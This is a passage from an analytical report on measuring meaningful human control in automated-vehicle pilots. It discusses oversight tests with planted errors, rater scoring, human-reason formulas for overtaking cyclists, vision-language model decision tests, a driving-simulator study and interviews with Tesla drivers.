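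Observed interventions show whether drivers can act on what they know, but interventions on public roads will be few and mostly harmless. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems in general, proposes a stricter standard. It credits human oversight only after a test with deliberately planted errors at a realistic workload. Assessors measure how many errors people catch, how often they intervene unnecessarily, how quickly they escalate a problem, and whether they have the authority to act. If a reviewer cannot block or reverse an action, the claim of oversight fails. Where the consequences are serious, *R-BED* does not accept an organisation's measurements of its own oversight.

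Planting errors in a car among real pedestrians would be reckless, and Calvert and colleagues likewise regard road pilots of critical situations as ethically unfeasible. Testers should therefore plant the errors on a closed track or in a simulator, preferably after a long stretch in which nothing goes wrong. A driver on a test track probably expects trouble and will be more alert than in ordinary traffic, so raters should treat the result as an upper estimate of how well the driver would respond on the road.

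Role descriptions are the easiest evidence to collect, but they can mislead. A signed description shows that the company told someone they were responsible, but a company looking for someone to blame would want that too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, warns that after an incident, organisations often assign responsibility to whoever approved the action, was monitoring the system or happened to be on call. That person may have lacked the authority to stop the action, the information to understand it, the tools to change it or the time to intervene. A useful role description would say which of these the person has, and a drill would check it. For example, an engineer who is supposed to be able to take a faulty software version off the road could be asked to do so without notice.

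The role descriptions should also name someone responsible for making sure the drivers understand the software. Dutch driving examiners told the Delft team that nobody had or felt this responsibility for the driver assistance in ordinary cars.

Assessing moral responsibility requires asking the people involved. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adapts the idea of a tracing interview from research on driving, and treats inconsistent answers as evidence that people do not share one understanding of who is responsible. In a pilot, interviewers could separately ask the driver, the engineer and the manager who should have prevented a recent takeover and who can stop it from happening again. Three different answers to the second question would be a bad sign even if everyone passed the knowledge test.

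Getting candid answers in interviews will be a problem. People who fear prosecution or dismissal have good reason to play down their responsibility, while those who want to keep their jobs may claim more of it than they feel. Using interviewers from outside the company would help, as would agreeing beforehand on who can see the transcripts.

### Raters and the limits of the scale

Santoni de Sio and colleagues do not say who scored the dual-mode vehicle or whether a second rater would have agreed. This hardly matters for an illustration, but a regulator could not rely on such a score. A pilot should have at least three raters, most of them independent of the company, who read the same evidence and score it separately before they discuss it.

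The pilot should then publish how closely the raters agreed. A common statistic for two raters is weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It treats scores of 2 and 3 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 0 and 5. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly everyone receives the same score, so the pilot should also publish the individual scores, with names removed.

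Taking the highest score makes the result more vulnerable to rating errors. Suppose ten engineers all deserve a 2 for moral awareness, and a rater has a 1 in 10 chance of mistakenly giving each of them a 3. The chance that at least one receives a 3 is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This chance rises with each person the company adds, and adding a name can never lower the score. The repaired rule has the same weakness, but it is milder because a mistake on one aspect raises the result only if the person's other scores are high enough. To prevent companies from padding the list, the pilot should finalize it before scoring starts.

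The scores are also ordinal, so they rank people but do not measure the distance between them. A 4 does not mean twice the understanding of a 2, and a final score of 2 out of 5 does not mean that a vehicle is 40% under control. Averages have no clear meaning on such a scale. The cascade avoids them by taking the highest or lowest score, which requires only an order. But when it keeps a 3 for moral awareness over a 4 for operational control, it assumes that scores on the two scales are comparable, which the numbers do not guarantee. If the raters adopted stricter descriptions for D, the final score could fall even though nobody in the pilot had changed.

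Written descriptions of each level would make this assumption visible and give the raters something to argue about. For aspect C, they might include:

- 1: knows that the car needs supervision, but cannot name situations in which it is likely to fail;
- 3: can name the main limits, and predicts what the car will do in most ordinary clips;
- 5: also predicts most of the mistakes that come without warning, and catches the planted errors in time.

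A pilot should always report the individual scores along with the final score. A vehicle that scores 5, 4, 2 and 2 gets the same final score as one that scores 2, 2, 2 and 2, even though the second also has trouble with basic operation.

### Scoring again after an update

A score applies to particular people using a particular version of the software. Updates can quickly change human control. One Tesla update created the distraction from games, and another removed it about a year later. An update can also lower a driver's score through no fault of her own. If the new version handles roundabouts better but now hesitates at bus stops, a driver used to the old version will watch for the wrong mistakes.

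*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a Delft dissertation, describes meaningful human control as a guiding principle for design rather than an end-state. On that view, the people running a pilot should not treat a good score as permanent certification.

Because repeating the whole assessment after every minor update would be impractical, the organisers could agree on a few triggers, such as an update that changes where the car may drive, which manoeuvres it makes or how it alerts the driver. Drivers would retake the parts of the test that cover the changed behaviour before carrying passengers with the new version. A near miss should also trigger a new assessment, as should the departure of the person whose scores determined the result. Drivers need occasional retesting even when the software stays the same,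 because over months of smooth trips they can learn its weaknesses or come to believe it has none. The organisers should store each set of scores with its date and software version, so that an investigator can find the scores that applied on the day of a crash.

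## How can a pilot measure whether the vehicle responds to human reasons?

Tracing scores describe people, so a pilot needs a separate test for tracking, which concerns the vehicle's behaviour. Delft researchers have studied tracking mainly through the everyday manoeuvre of overtaking a cyclist. They took the scenario from a video of a Tesla in automated mode that stayed behind a slow cyclist on a road with double solid yellow lines, although the opposite lane was empty. Crossing the lines would have been illegal, but staying behind delayed the passenger and kept the car close behind the cyclist.

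### The proximity scale

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, devised the proximity scale to order human reasons by their closeness to the vehicle's behaviour. They started from the work of the psychologist John Michon, who divided driving into strategic planning, such as choosing a route; tactical manoeuvring, such as overtaking; and operational control, such as steering. On Michon's model, a car might count as under human control merely because it takes its passenger to the right address. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wanted a stricter test that also covers people outside the car. Their test includes road signs and traffic rules because these express the intentions of the people who made them.

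*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, which borrows the scale for rescue robots, lists four kinds of reason: values, norms, plans and intentions. Intentions are the simplest and usually the closest in time to what the machine does. Applied to the cyclist, the scale might look like this:

| Who | Reason | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Society | Nobody should get hurt for the sake of a faster trip | Value (most distant) |
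| Regulator | Automated vehicles should obey traffic law | Norm |
| Road authority | Nobody should cross the line on this stretch | Norm, painted on the road |
| Manufacturer | The car should avoid crashes and drive smoothly | Plan, made long before the trip |
| Passenger | Get to work on time; get past this cyclist | Plan; intention |
| Cyclist | Ride on without a car too close behind or alongside | Intention (closest) |

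A reason's place depends partly on how we describe it. Saving time is a plan when it determines the route and an intention when it prompts an overtake. A reason closer to the manoeuvre is also not necessarily more important. The passenger's wish to get past the cyclist is closer to the manoeuvre than society's concern for the cyclist's life, but it plainly matters less.

### Why one good drive is not enough

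Suppose a test car follows the cyclist for half a minute, then passes with plenty of room where the road widens. The car may have waited because of the double line, because of the cyclist's safety, or because its software treats any slow object as queued traffic. To find out which, testers have to change one feature of the scene and keep the rest the same. If they replace the double line with a broken one, a car that was waiting only because of the law should now pass.

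If the car still waits after testers remove the double line from a scene, the law against crossing it may have played no part, or something else may also have kept the car waiting. When there is a double line and an oncoming lorry, either is reason enough to wait, so removing one changes nothing even if the car responds to both. Testers therefore need several starting scenes, including some in which the reasons are almost evenly balanced, so that a single change could alter the decision.

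Pilot tests also need to include changes that should not affect the car's behaviour. If a car overtakes a parked van sooner just because the van carries a different advertisement, it is responding to something that no person has as a reason for overtaking sooner.

### Which reasons do experts name?

A pilot team needs a list of human reasons before it can vary them in tests. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. They first asked what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into thirteen categories. These include obvious ones, such as safety, legality, efficiency and comfort, as well as some that are easier to forget, including emissions, fairness, local driving customs and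 whether other people can tell what the car is about to do.

The experts then watched a clip of the cyclist case. The passenger had an important meeting, the cyclist was going half the car's speed, and the opposite lane was empty. Those who expected the car to stay behind mostly cited the law and safety. Several said it *should* overtake, even across the double line, and only one, the legal expert, said it should stay behind.

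The experts consistently put safety first, and many would set legality aside when it conflicted with safety or traffic flow. But they disagreed about what safety required. One thought the car should avoid a risky manoeuvre, while another thought a long queue behind a bicycle was also risky. Local law mattered as well. An expert from the United Kingdom expected the car to overtake, saying that drivers there may pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph.

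This is a useful checklist for a pilot, but a poor substitute for asking the people affected. Suryana and colleagues recruited specialists through their own networks and then referrals, mostly in the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. They did not set out to interview people as cyclists or passengers, or people who ride or drive on a particular pilot's route.

### Turning reasons into scores

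The Delft group has also expressed three of these reasons as formulas. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), a simulated car receives a score from 0 to 1 for how well it satisfies each of three people:

- **Policymaker:** 1 while the car keeps to its own side, and e^(−0.2x) when it is x metres over the centre line.
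- **Driver:** 1 for the first 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist, then e^(−0.2(t − 10)) after t seconds.
- **Cyclist:** a distance score multiplied by a time score. The distance score is 1 beyond 8 metres and e^(−0.2(8 − d)) at d metres. The time score is 1 for the first 5 seconds at such close range, then e^(−0.2(t − 5)).

When any score falls below 0.7, the car has to plan again. Without this trigger, the simulated car followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds. With it, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, and the car crossed the line, passed the cyclist and finished in 18 seconds. The trigger shows that somebody's reason is not being met, but Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that it does not resolve conflicts between reasons.

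A companion paper by Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, therefore scores whole candidate paths, or trajectories, and compares them:

S(T) = B(w) · Σ_i w_i Σ_b α_ib F_ib(T).

F_ib(T) measures how well path T satisfies reason b of person i, averaged over time. The weight α_ib is how important that reason is to them, and w_i is how important the person is. In the cyclist case, each person has only one reason, so the sum is a weighted average of three scores.

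B is a balance function, intended to discourage weightings that neglect somebody:

B(w) = [1 − √((1/n) Σ_i (w_i − w_i*)²) / √(Σ_i (w_i*)²)] · min_i (w_i / w_i*),

where w_i* is the ideal weight, normally the same for all n people. With equal weights, B is 1. If the driver gets 0.6 and the other two get 0.2 each, the term in square brackets is 0.673 and the smallest ratio is 0.6, so B is 0.404. Suryana and colleagues report 0.487, which does not follow from their formula.

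A more serious weakness of the function is that B cannot change which path scores highest, because it depends only on the weights and so multiplies every path's score by the same number. B visibly affects the choice only when somebody's weight is exactly zero, because then every path scores zero. A cyclist with a weight of 0.01 would have almost no influence on the choice, and B would not correct that.

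### Why the closest pass won

Suryana and colleagues compared passing a cyclist at a close, medium or wide distance with staying behind. When everyone's reasons had equal weight, the close pass scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving more weight to the cyclist's reasons favoured the wide pass, while giving more weight to the policymaker's reasons favoured staying behind.

A simplified calculation suggests why the close pass did so well. Suppose that a path lasts 20 seconds and the car is near the cyclist for 2 of them. It can pass 1 metre from the cyclist and 1 metre over the line, or 2 metres from the cyclist and 2 metres over the line. For the close pass, the cyclist's average score is (18 + 2e^(−1.4))/20, or 0.925. The other scores follow in the same way:

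| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 0.925 | 0.930 |
| Policymaker | 0.982 | 0.967 |
| Driver | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.969 | 0.966 |

Doubling the gap barely raises the cyclist's score, because that score starts falling at 8 metres and is already near its minimum in the last two metres. The policymaker's score falls fastest just beyond the line. For the wide pass to score higher overall, the cyclist's score would need about 2.7 times the weight of the policymaker's.

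Few cyclists would think the difference between 1 metre and 2 metres is worth only 0.005. Suryana's dissertation allows other ways of combining the moments of a path, but if the worst moment were used instead of the average, the close pass would still rank higher in this example. The problem is the shape of the curves, which nobody has checked against cyclists' judgements of these particular passes.

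The experts called safety non-negotiable, yet this method lets better lane discipline make up for less clearance around the cyclist. A pilot could avoid that by setting a minimum passing distance that no weighting can override. Before comparing weighted totals, it could also require each person's score to stay above a minimum, as the replanning trigger does.

### Do stated reasons change a model's decision?

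Formulas like these require someone to write down each reason. Some experimental driving software instead uses vision-language models, which take in images and text and can explain their decisions in words. Such an explanation may sound plausible but have had no influence on the decision. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by changing the reasons given to a model and observing whether its decision changes.

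Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received a simulator image of the cyclist and a description of the scene. The car had been following the cyclist for 24 seconds, and nothing was coming the other way. The model had to choose between overtaking and staying behind. Some instructions also included the thirteen categories of reasons from the interviews, with avoiding physical harm always first. Some told the model to reason step by step or to compare the two options as separate branches. The table gives the number of overtakes in 30 runs.

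| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, two branches | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Supplying reasons clearly changed the behavior of the two larger models. But Suryana and colleagues always supplied all thirteen reasons together, so the result does not show which ones mattered. The perfect scores were also fragile. In further runs of the same scene, GPT-4.1 overtook 29 times out of 30 when its explanation had to be short, but only 15 or 23 times, depending on the reasoning method, when the length was not limited.

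In the next stage they kept the reasons in place, added an oncoming car and varied the circumstances, with 30 runs for each of 120 combinations. They then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model of how each factor changes the odds of overtaking. In the starting case the oncoming car was 1.7 seconds from a collision, nobody was behind, the passenger was in no hurry, the car had been following for 12 seconds and the explanation could be any length. The estimated chance of overtaking was 12.4%. Changing one factor at a time had these effects:

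| Change | Chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds away | 74.3% |
| Another vehicle behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| Following for 24 seconds | 11.9% (no significant effect) |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The response to the oncoming car is what one would hope for. The limit on explanation length is more troubling, because it had the largest coefficient in the regression but is not a reason for or against overtaking. A safety engineer would want to know why a formatting instruction can stop the car from overtaking a bicycle.

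The effect of the hurried passenger is harder to judge. Suryana and colleagues expected urgency to increase overtaking and treat the decrease as a limitation. But a city might be pleased that a passenger cannot pressure the car to overtake when another vehicle is approaching. Unless the people running a pilot decide beforehand how the behaviour should change, the same result can count as a success or a failure.

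Their choice of "correct" answer raises a similar problem. They preferred the two-branch instructions partly because these produced 28 overtakes in 30 runs with an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, and they counted overtaking as agreement with the experts. But the experts had seen an empty opposite lane, so their advice may not apply when a car is approaching.

The study also tested general-purpose models on still images, and newer models were already available at the time, so its results are weak evidence about any car on the road in late 2026. The method is more useful because it requires access only to a system's inputs and outputs. Testers could apply it to learned driving software that has no readable rules.

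### A protocol for the road

A pilot could combine these pieces, starting with a list of people and reasons drawn up before the first trip. The organisers could begin with the thirteen categories, then ask cyclists, passengers, bus drivers and emergency services along the route what is missing. For each reason, they would write down which change in the scene should affect the car's behaviour, and in which direction. For the cyclist, part of the list might read:

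| Change in the scene | Whose reason | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car is nearer | Cyclist, passenger and oncoming driver | Become less willing to pass |
| Double line becomes a broken line | Road authority | Become more willing to pass |
| Cyclist starts to wobble | Cyclist | Leave more room or stay back |
| Passenger is late | Passenger | Perhaps pass sooner, but never closer |
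| Parked van carries a different advertisement | Nobody | Behave the same |

During the pilot, the vehicles would record real encounters with cyclists, including uneventful ones in which the car just waited. If testers kept only the takeovers and near misses, they would miss cases in which the car should have acted but did not. When a driver steers against the automation, that is another sign that the car may be failing to respond to someone's reasons, but like a takeover, it appears only if the driver reacts.

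The testers would then replay each encounter in a simulator, using the same version of the driving software. They should first run it unchanged. If the simulated car does not do roughly what the real one did, the simulation is leaving out something important and cannot support conclusions about a changed scene. If it passes, they can change one item from the list and run it again, many times if the software's decisions vary. Thirty runs are rather few, because a car that never overtakes in 30 replays could still have a true overtaking rate of nearly 10%.

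Replays are also limited because a recorded cyclist does not react to the car. On the road, a cyclist might pull over if the car stayed behind longer, or swerve if it came closer. Testers can give the simulated cyclist a model of human behaviour, but the result then depends on the model as well as the car. For a few important cases, they could check the result on a closed track with a dummy on a bicycle.

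Finally, road users would judge the outcomes. They could watch the original and altered versions from the cyclist's position, the passenger's seat and the car behind, without knowing which was real, and say what the car should have done and why. Suryana and colleagues point out that their formulas may not match people's judgments; a police officer, for instance, may regard crossing the line as simply illegal, however briefly the car does it. The pilot should report each group's answers separately, because an average could hide that passengers liked a pass that frightened the cyclists.

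### Who decides whose reasons count?

This method requires someone to have decided what the car should do when reasons conflict. A critic could say that this decision is the real difficulty, and that scoring only hides it in the weights. Santoni de Sio and colleagues largely accept the point. They call the choice of relevant people and reasons mostly "a societal process of normative decision making", and say that nobody can or should standardise it once and for all. They intend the proximity scale to help with that process.

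This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves open who makes the choice while a car waits behind a bicycle. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, examine three strategies for getting automated vehicles, human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians to share a road, each of which assigns the decision, or its burden, to different parties.

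Automated vehicles could imitate human drivers, who often cross the line to pass a cyclist. Other people would find such a car easier to predict, but its designers would in effect have legalised something the legislature had forbidden. A human driver who breaks a rule to avoid a greater harm can explain that choice to a judge, but it is unclear how a machine could do the same.

People could instead adapt to the vehicles, perhaps with wearable devices that warn cyclists and pedestrians of danger. Mecacci and colleagues object that this restricts the freedom of people who never chose to have automated vehicles on their roads. They cite a European expert group's view that the vehicles should adapt to vulnerable road users.

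The remaining strategy leaves difficult situations to a human driver. Several of Suryana's experts expected the driver to lose patience, take the wheel and overtake. This strategy makes accountability clearer if the driver can take over, but it means giving up full automation in cities.

Mecacci and colleagues favour a mixture that depends on the context, and suggest asking who should control each part of the traffic system. In the cyclist example, a legislature could say when any vehicle may cross a solid line to overtake, the road authority could mark the stretches where this is safe, and the manufacturer could build the car to comply. Engineers would then not decide alone which laws matter.

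A pilot can inform such decisions by showing their consequences. For example, it could show a council that the car waits behind cyclists for an average of 40 seconds under one set of weights, and that a small change to those weights makes it pass too close for most riders' comfort. Testers can also infer from the car's behaviour which weights would explain it. If the car acts as though the passenger matters three times as much as the cyclist, somebody should have to justify that, even if nobody at the company chose that ratio.

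However, no number of recorded trips can show what the weights ought to be. The panel's verdicts also need care, because what people want can differ from what they have good reason to want. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that tracking requires normative reasons, meaning considerations that justify an action, and that a system that tracks the wrong kind of reason is morally problematic. If most passengers on a panel approved of overtaking on a blind bend, a car that did so would be responding to their wishes, but overtaking there would still be wrong.

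The panel's answers, the reasons people gave, and the safety evidence should therefore go to whoever has the authority to set the rule. If a city has the authority to require cars to wait behind cyclists on narrow streets and does so, testers can check whether the cars wait and whether they stop waiting when the street widens.

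## What do studies of drivers show about perceived and actual control?

The person supervising a vehicle can report things that no log records, such as whether they expected a manoeuvre or thought it was their job to stop it, so whoever runs a pilot needs to question the drivers. But people can feel in control of a car when they have little control over it. Delft researchers have looked for this mismatch in a driving simulator and in interviews with Tesla drivers, and their results suggest that a driver's sense of control should not be used as a measure of actual control.

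### Four properties that a questionnaire can ask about

Few drivers could say whether a car meets the tracking and tracing conditions. The newest Delft questionnaire starts instead from four properties that Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed in *Meaningful human control* to help engineers apply the theory:

1. The system has an explicit *moral operational design domain*. This covers where the system ought to operate as well as where it can. A hammer can serve as a weapon, for instance, but it ought not to.
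2. The people and the system have compatible *representations* of each other, the task and the surroundings. This fails if the driver believes the car is in charge while the software treats the driver as in charge.
3. People have the *ability and authority* to control the system. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.
4. Explicit *links* connect the system's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Through the forward link, people who make a morally significant decision know at the time that they are responsible for it. Through the backward link, an investigator can start from an outcome and find the decisions behind it.

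A driver who may brake at any time but has lost track of the traffic has the authority to control the car but not the ability, so the third property is missing. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth property may demand more than the original tracing condition, because someone must be able to inspect the links. Drivers can describe their own awareness of responsibility, but the backward link depends on records.

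### A simulator study with a failure on every automated drive

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) turned three of these properties into questions and compared the answers with how people drove. They recruited 24 students and researchers at Delft, aged 23 to 36. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The simulated car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-lane rural road, where it had to overtake slower vehicles despite oncoming traffic. Participants could steer but not brake or accelerate.

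After one manual drive, each participant completed eight automated drives of about 100 seconds, four in each of two modes:

- Under *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation turn the wheel together, and the driver feels the automation's force through it.
- Under *traded control*, only one of them steers at a time. If the driver applies more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, the automation gives way. It gradually resumes steering once the driver has stayed below that level for more than a second.

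On every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcycle as though the system had not detected it. The failure was silent, and the car would have hit the motorcycle if the participant had done nothing. The researchers varied the motorcycle's position in the traffic, but they had warned participants that the system could make detection errors and that they would need to intervene.

The table compares behaviour in the two modes. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the mode had no effect.

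| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control | p |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 standard deviations shorter | < 0.001 |
| Greatest force on the wheel | 0.57 standard deviations lower | < 0.001 |
| Number of takeovers | 1.37 standard deviations higher | < 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.35 standard deviations longer | 0.03 |
| Steering conflict, steering reversals, smoothness, deviation from the planned path | No clear difference | 0.36 to 0.99 |

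Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how George and colleagues measured it. Under shared control, they counted a reaction as soon as the driver's force opposed the automation's, which could happen if the driver was just holding the wheel steady when the car began to turn. Under traded control, they counted a reaction only when the driver took authority from the automation. The takeover counts have a similar problem. Time to collision avoids this problem because it depends on the vehicles' positions and speeds. It also favoured shared control, though the evidence for that difference is weaker.

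After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. They rated shared control higher on having sufficient control, understanding the vehicle, working together with it, safety, and trust. Ratings for the two modes did not clearly differ on whether drivers felt the vehicle understood them or whether they felt responsible.

### Why did slower drivers feel more in control?

George and colleagues predicted 15 relationships between the ratings and the driving measures, and only one came out as predicted. The more a driver's steering conflicted with the automation's, the less the driver felt that the vehicle understood them (β = −0.34, p = 0.001). Here β is the slope in a statistical model that also accounts for the control mode, the other driving measures and differences between participants.

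In fact, the automation followed a prerecorded path and did not adapt to the driver. George and colleagues conclude that designers may be able to create a feeling of mutual understanding just by tuning the controls. A steering wheel that is easy to override gives the driver more control, but it doesn't make the automation better at responding to human reasons. A pilot that used this rating as evidence of tracking could give a system a better score just because its wheel is easy to turn.

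In another result that went against the prediction, participants tended to report *more* control when they reacted more slowly to the failure (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). Complacency is one possible explanation, since people who feel in control may relax and respond late. George and colleagues doubt this because shared control brought both a stronger sense of control and faster reactions. But their model adjusts for the mode, so complacency could still slow people down within each mode even if shared control speeds everyone up. They also suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control.

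Whether some of the results are significant depends on the threshold used. George and colleagues test their predictions at 0.05. Suryana, reporting the same experiment in the dissertation, gives a threshold of 0.025 in the text and lower ones in the tables. The result for steering conflict is significant at all of these thresholds, as are the differences between modes in reaction time, force and takeovers. The difference in time to collision is not significant at the dissertation's thresholds. The link between slow reactions and a sense of control is significant at 0.025 but not at 0.001, the threshold given for it in the table.

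If none of the 15 predicted relationships existed and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 54% chance (1 − 0.95^15) of at least one p-value below 0.05. The link between slow reactions and a sense of control is therefore not yet established among drivers, but it is worth testing in a pilot.

The participants were also young, came from one university community and often had little experience with automated vehicles. They faced no physical danger, and a failure every couple of minutes gave them reason to stay alert. A driver who has supervised a car for months without trouble might react much more slowly. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as general findings about drivers.

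Responsibility ratings were high in both modes. George and colleagues think that telling people about their responsibility beforehand was enough to make them accept it, even where the system limited their ability to act on it. If so, a company could obtain a high score by briefing drivers, which makes such a rating weak evidence for tracing. The rating also measures only whether drivers are aware of their responsibility, not whether an investigator could trace a crash back to anyone's decision.

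In their written answers, participants described feeling more responsible when overtaking or when they distrusted the system, and less responsible on quiet, straight roads. Under shared control, one participant felt less responsible because the wheel seemed to force certain moves. These themes are useful leads, but sorting the factors took a good deal of judgement, as two coders initially agreed on only 38 of 57 and settled the rest by discussion.

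### What Tesla drivers reported in 2022

People who use automation every day can describe habits that cannot form in a 90-minute experiment. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023), Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla drivers between February and June 2022. Most had access to both Autopilot, intended for highways, and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, which also worked on city streets. Despite its name, FSD Beta was a level 2 system that required constant supervision.

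The researchers recruited the interviewees through online Tesla communities, and 91% were male. Tesla had also chosen who could use FSD Beta, partly by their safety scores. The interviewees were therefore probably more enthusiastic about the technology than ordinary drivers, and perhaps more careful.

With Autopilot, 73 interviewees described a lower workload and 47 described being more aware of their surroundings. But 22 described relying on it too much, and drivers reported letting their minds wander, falling asleep, or putting weights on the steering wheel to defeat the check that their hands were on it. FSD Beta was less dependable and kept its drivers more alert. Because they had to be ready for its mistakes, 25 described a higher workload and 19 described more stress.

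Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, returned to these interviews to compare drivers' feelings with tracking. They searched for passages in which someone described accelerating, braking, changing lanes or keeping in lane together with a feeling of safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver had reason to want. Added up over the four tasks, the passages about safety divide as follows:

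| | Car tracked the driver's reason | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Driver felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Driver felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |

Every passage about feeling unsafe involved a tracking failure, but so did about a quarter of the passages about feeling safe. Some drivers felt safe because they could correct the car. One kept a foot near the accelerator to override sudden braking. That can be a good reason to feel safe, but a researcher who asked only about unsafe moments would have missed 13 of the 50 tracking failures. The researchers judged both the car's behaviour and the driver's feelings from the driver's own words, so the counts have no independent check.

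### Does the car meet the standard?

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) later assessed both conditions more fully in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, using 99 of the interviews. They left out four German interviews to avoid translation errors.

For tracking, they considered four safety features: emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and a feature that keeps the car from leaving its lane. They compared drivers' accounts with Tesla's published descriptions, which they used to represent the manufacturer's expectations, and noted whether the driver felt safe or trusted the feature. If a feature worked as Tesla described and the driver had a positive view of it, they counted both the manufacturer's and the driver's expectations as tracked.

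Blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping met both tests in more than 80% of mentions. Drivers credited emergency braking and collision warnings with preventing crashes, but also reported unnecessary braking by the car and failures to react to debris. Sometimes a feature worked as Tesla described but not as the driver wanted, such as when a car stayed in its lane while passing uncomfortably close to parked vehicles.

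This time, the researchers found no case in which a feature failed and the driver still viewed it positively. That seems to contradict the 13 passages in the earlier analysis of the same interviews, but the two analyses covered different functions and used different criteria. The researchers first assessed whether the car did what the driver wanted, and later whether a feature worked as its manufacturer described. The people running a pilot should therefore decide whose reasons they are testing before anyone codes the interviews.

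Even then, some cases will be hard to classify. One car stayed in a lane that had become a turning lane and then drove straight on. Suryana and colleagues write that the lane-keeping feature was still functioning as intended, but they coded the event as a failure to function as intended.

For tracing, they treated the driver as the responsible person because Tesla's guidelines do, and took their criteria from Tesla's instructions:

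| Criterion | Evidence of meeting it | Number of drivers who mentioned each point |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Hands on the wheel; staying alert | 39 drove with both hands on the wheel and 13 with one; 26 said their alertness depended on which system they were using |
| Capability | Readiness to correct the car | 19 described readiness at the wheel and 10 at the pedals; 28 said it depended on the system |
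| Moral awareness | Accepting responsibility for the car's operation | 19 agreed that they must keep control and responsibility |

These are counts of people who raised a theme in conversation, so the figure of 19 for moral awareness does not mean that the other 80 rejected responsibility.

Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither system fully satisfied meaningful human control. Drivers generally knew the rules and accepted responsibility, but many were less attentive with Autopilot on highways, where they trusted it most. The conclusion is reasonable, though the knowledge criterion is easier to meet than the tracing condition. A driver can know that both hands belong on the wheel without knowing when the software is likely to miss a motorcycle. According to the Dutch driving examiners, nobody felt responsible for giving drivers that understanding.

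The technology has also changed since the interviews. Tesla renamed FSD Beta "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", replaced much of its hand-written driving code with neural networks, and came to rely more on a cabin camera to check whether drivers are watching the road. The particular failures that drivers described in 2022 are therefore poor evidence about how a Tesla drives in late 2026. Drivers may still tend to relax as a system becomes more dependable. If so, better software could make the remaining errors harder for them to catch, unless the camera keeps them attentive.

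### Why vehicle data cannot establish tracing

Suryana concludes from the simulator experiment that telemetry, the data on how the car and driver behave, can capture aspects of tracking in particular events, but that nobody can infer tracing from behaviour alone. For example, telemetry can show when the driver and the automation were steering in different directions. Researchers then know which moments to examine, but they still have to decide whose reason should have prevailed.

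Tracing is harder because the same behaviour can come from different states of mind. Suppose two drivers steer away from a motorcycle at the same moment and with the same force. One knows that the car often misses motorcycles and is watching for them. The other happens to look up in time. Their identical steering data do not show which driver understood the system, or whether either felt responsible for what the car did. An eye-tracking camera could show who was watching the road, but not what each driver knew about the system.

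The experiment offers some support for this. Neither the number of takeovers nor the deviation from the planned path was clearly related to how responsible participants felt. But with only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship, so the example of the two drivers is the better argument.

Suryana goes further in one of the propositions accompanying the dissertation, claiming that the only way to keep human operators feeling responsible is to make sure they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. This fits the accounts of stressed FSD Beta users and of simulator participants who felt most responsible when they trusted the system least. But "only" is too strong, since simulator participants also mentioned their legal and moral accountability. The proposition would also be a bad principle for designing a car, because constantly alarming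 drivers may make them feel strongly responsible while making crashes more likely. George and colleagues warn that requiring more interventions may conflict with safety.

### What a pilot should collect from its drivers

A pilot needs evidence of what each driver did, experienced and understood. The simulator study collected evidence of what drivers did and experienced, while the Tesla interviews mainly covered what they experienced. Neither included a separate test of whether drivers could predict the system's errors.

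Behavioural data should include the driver's steering and braking, the automation's commands and the positions of nearby road users, all with synchronised timestamps. The organisers should define a reaction the same way for every vehicle and control mode. Otherwise, reaction times may differ only because the definitions do.

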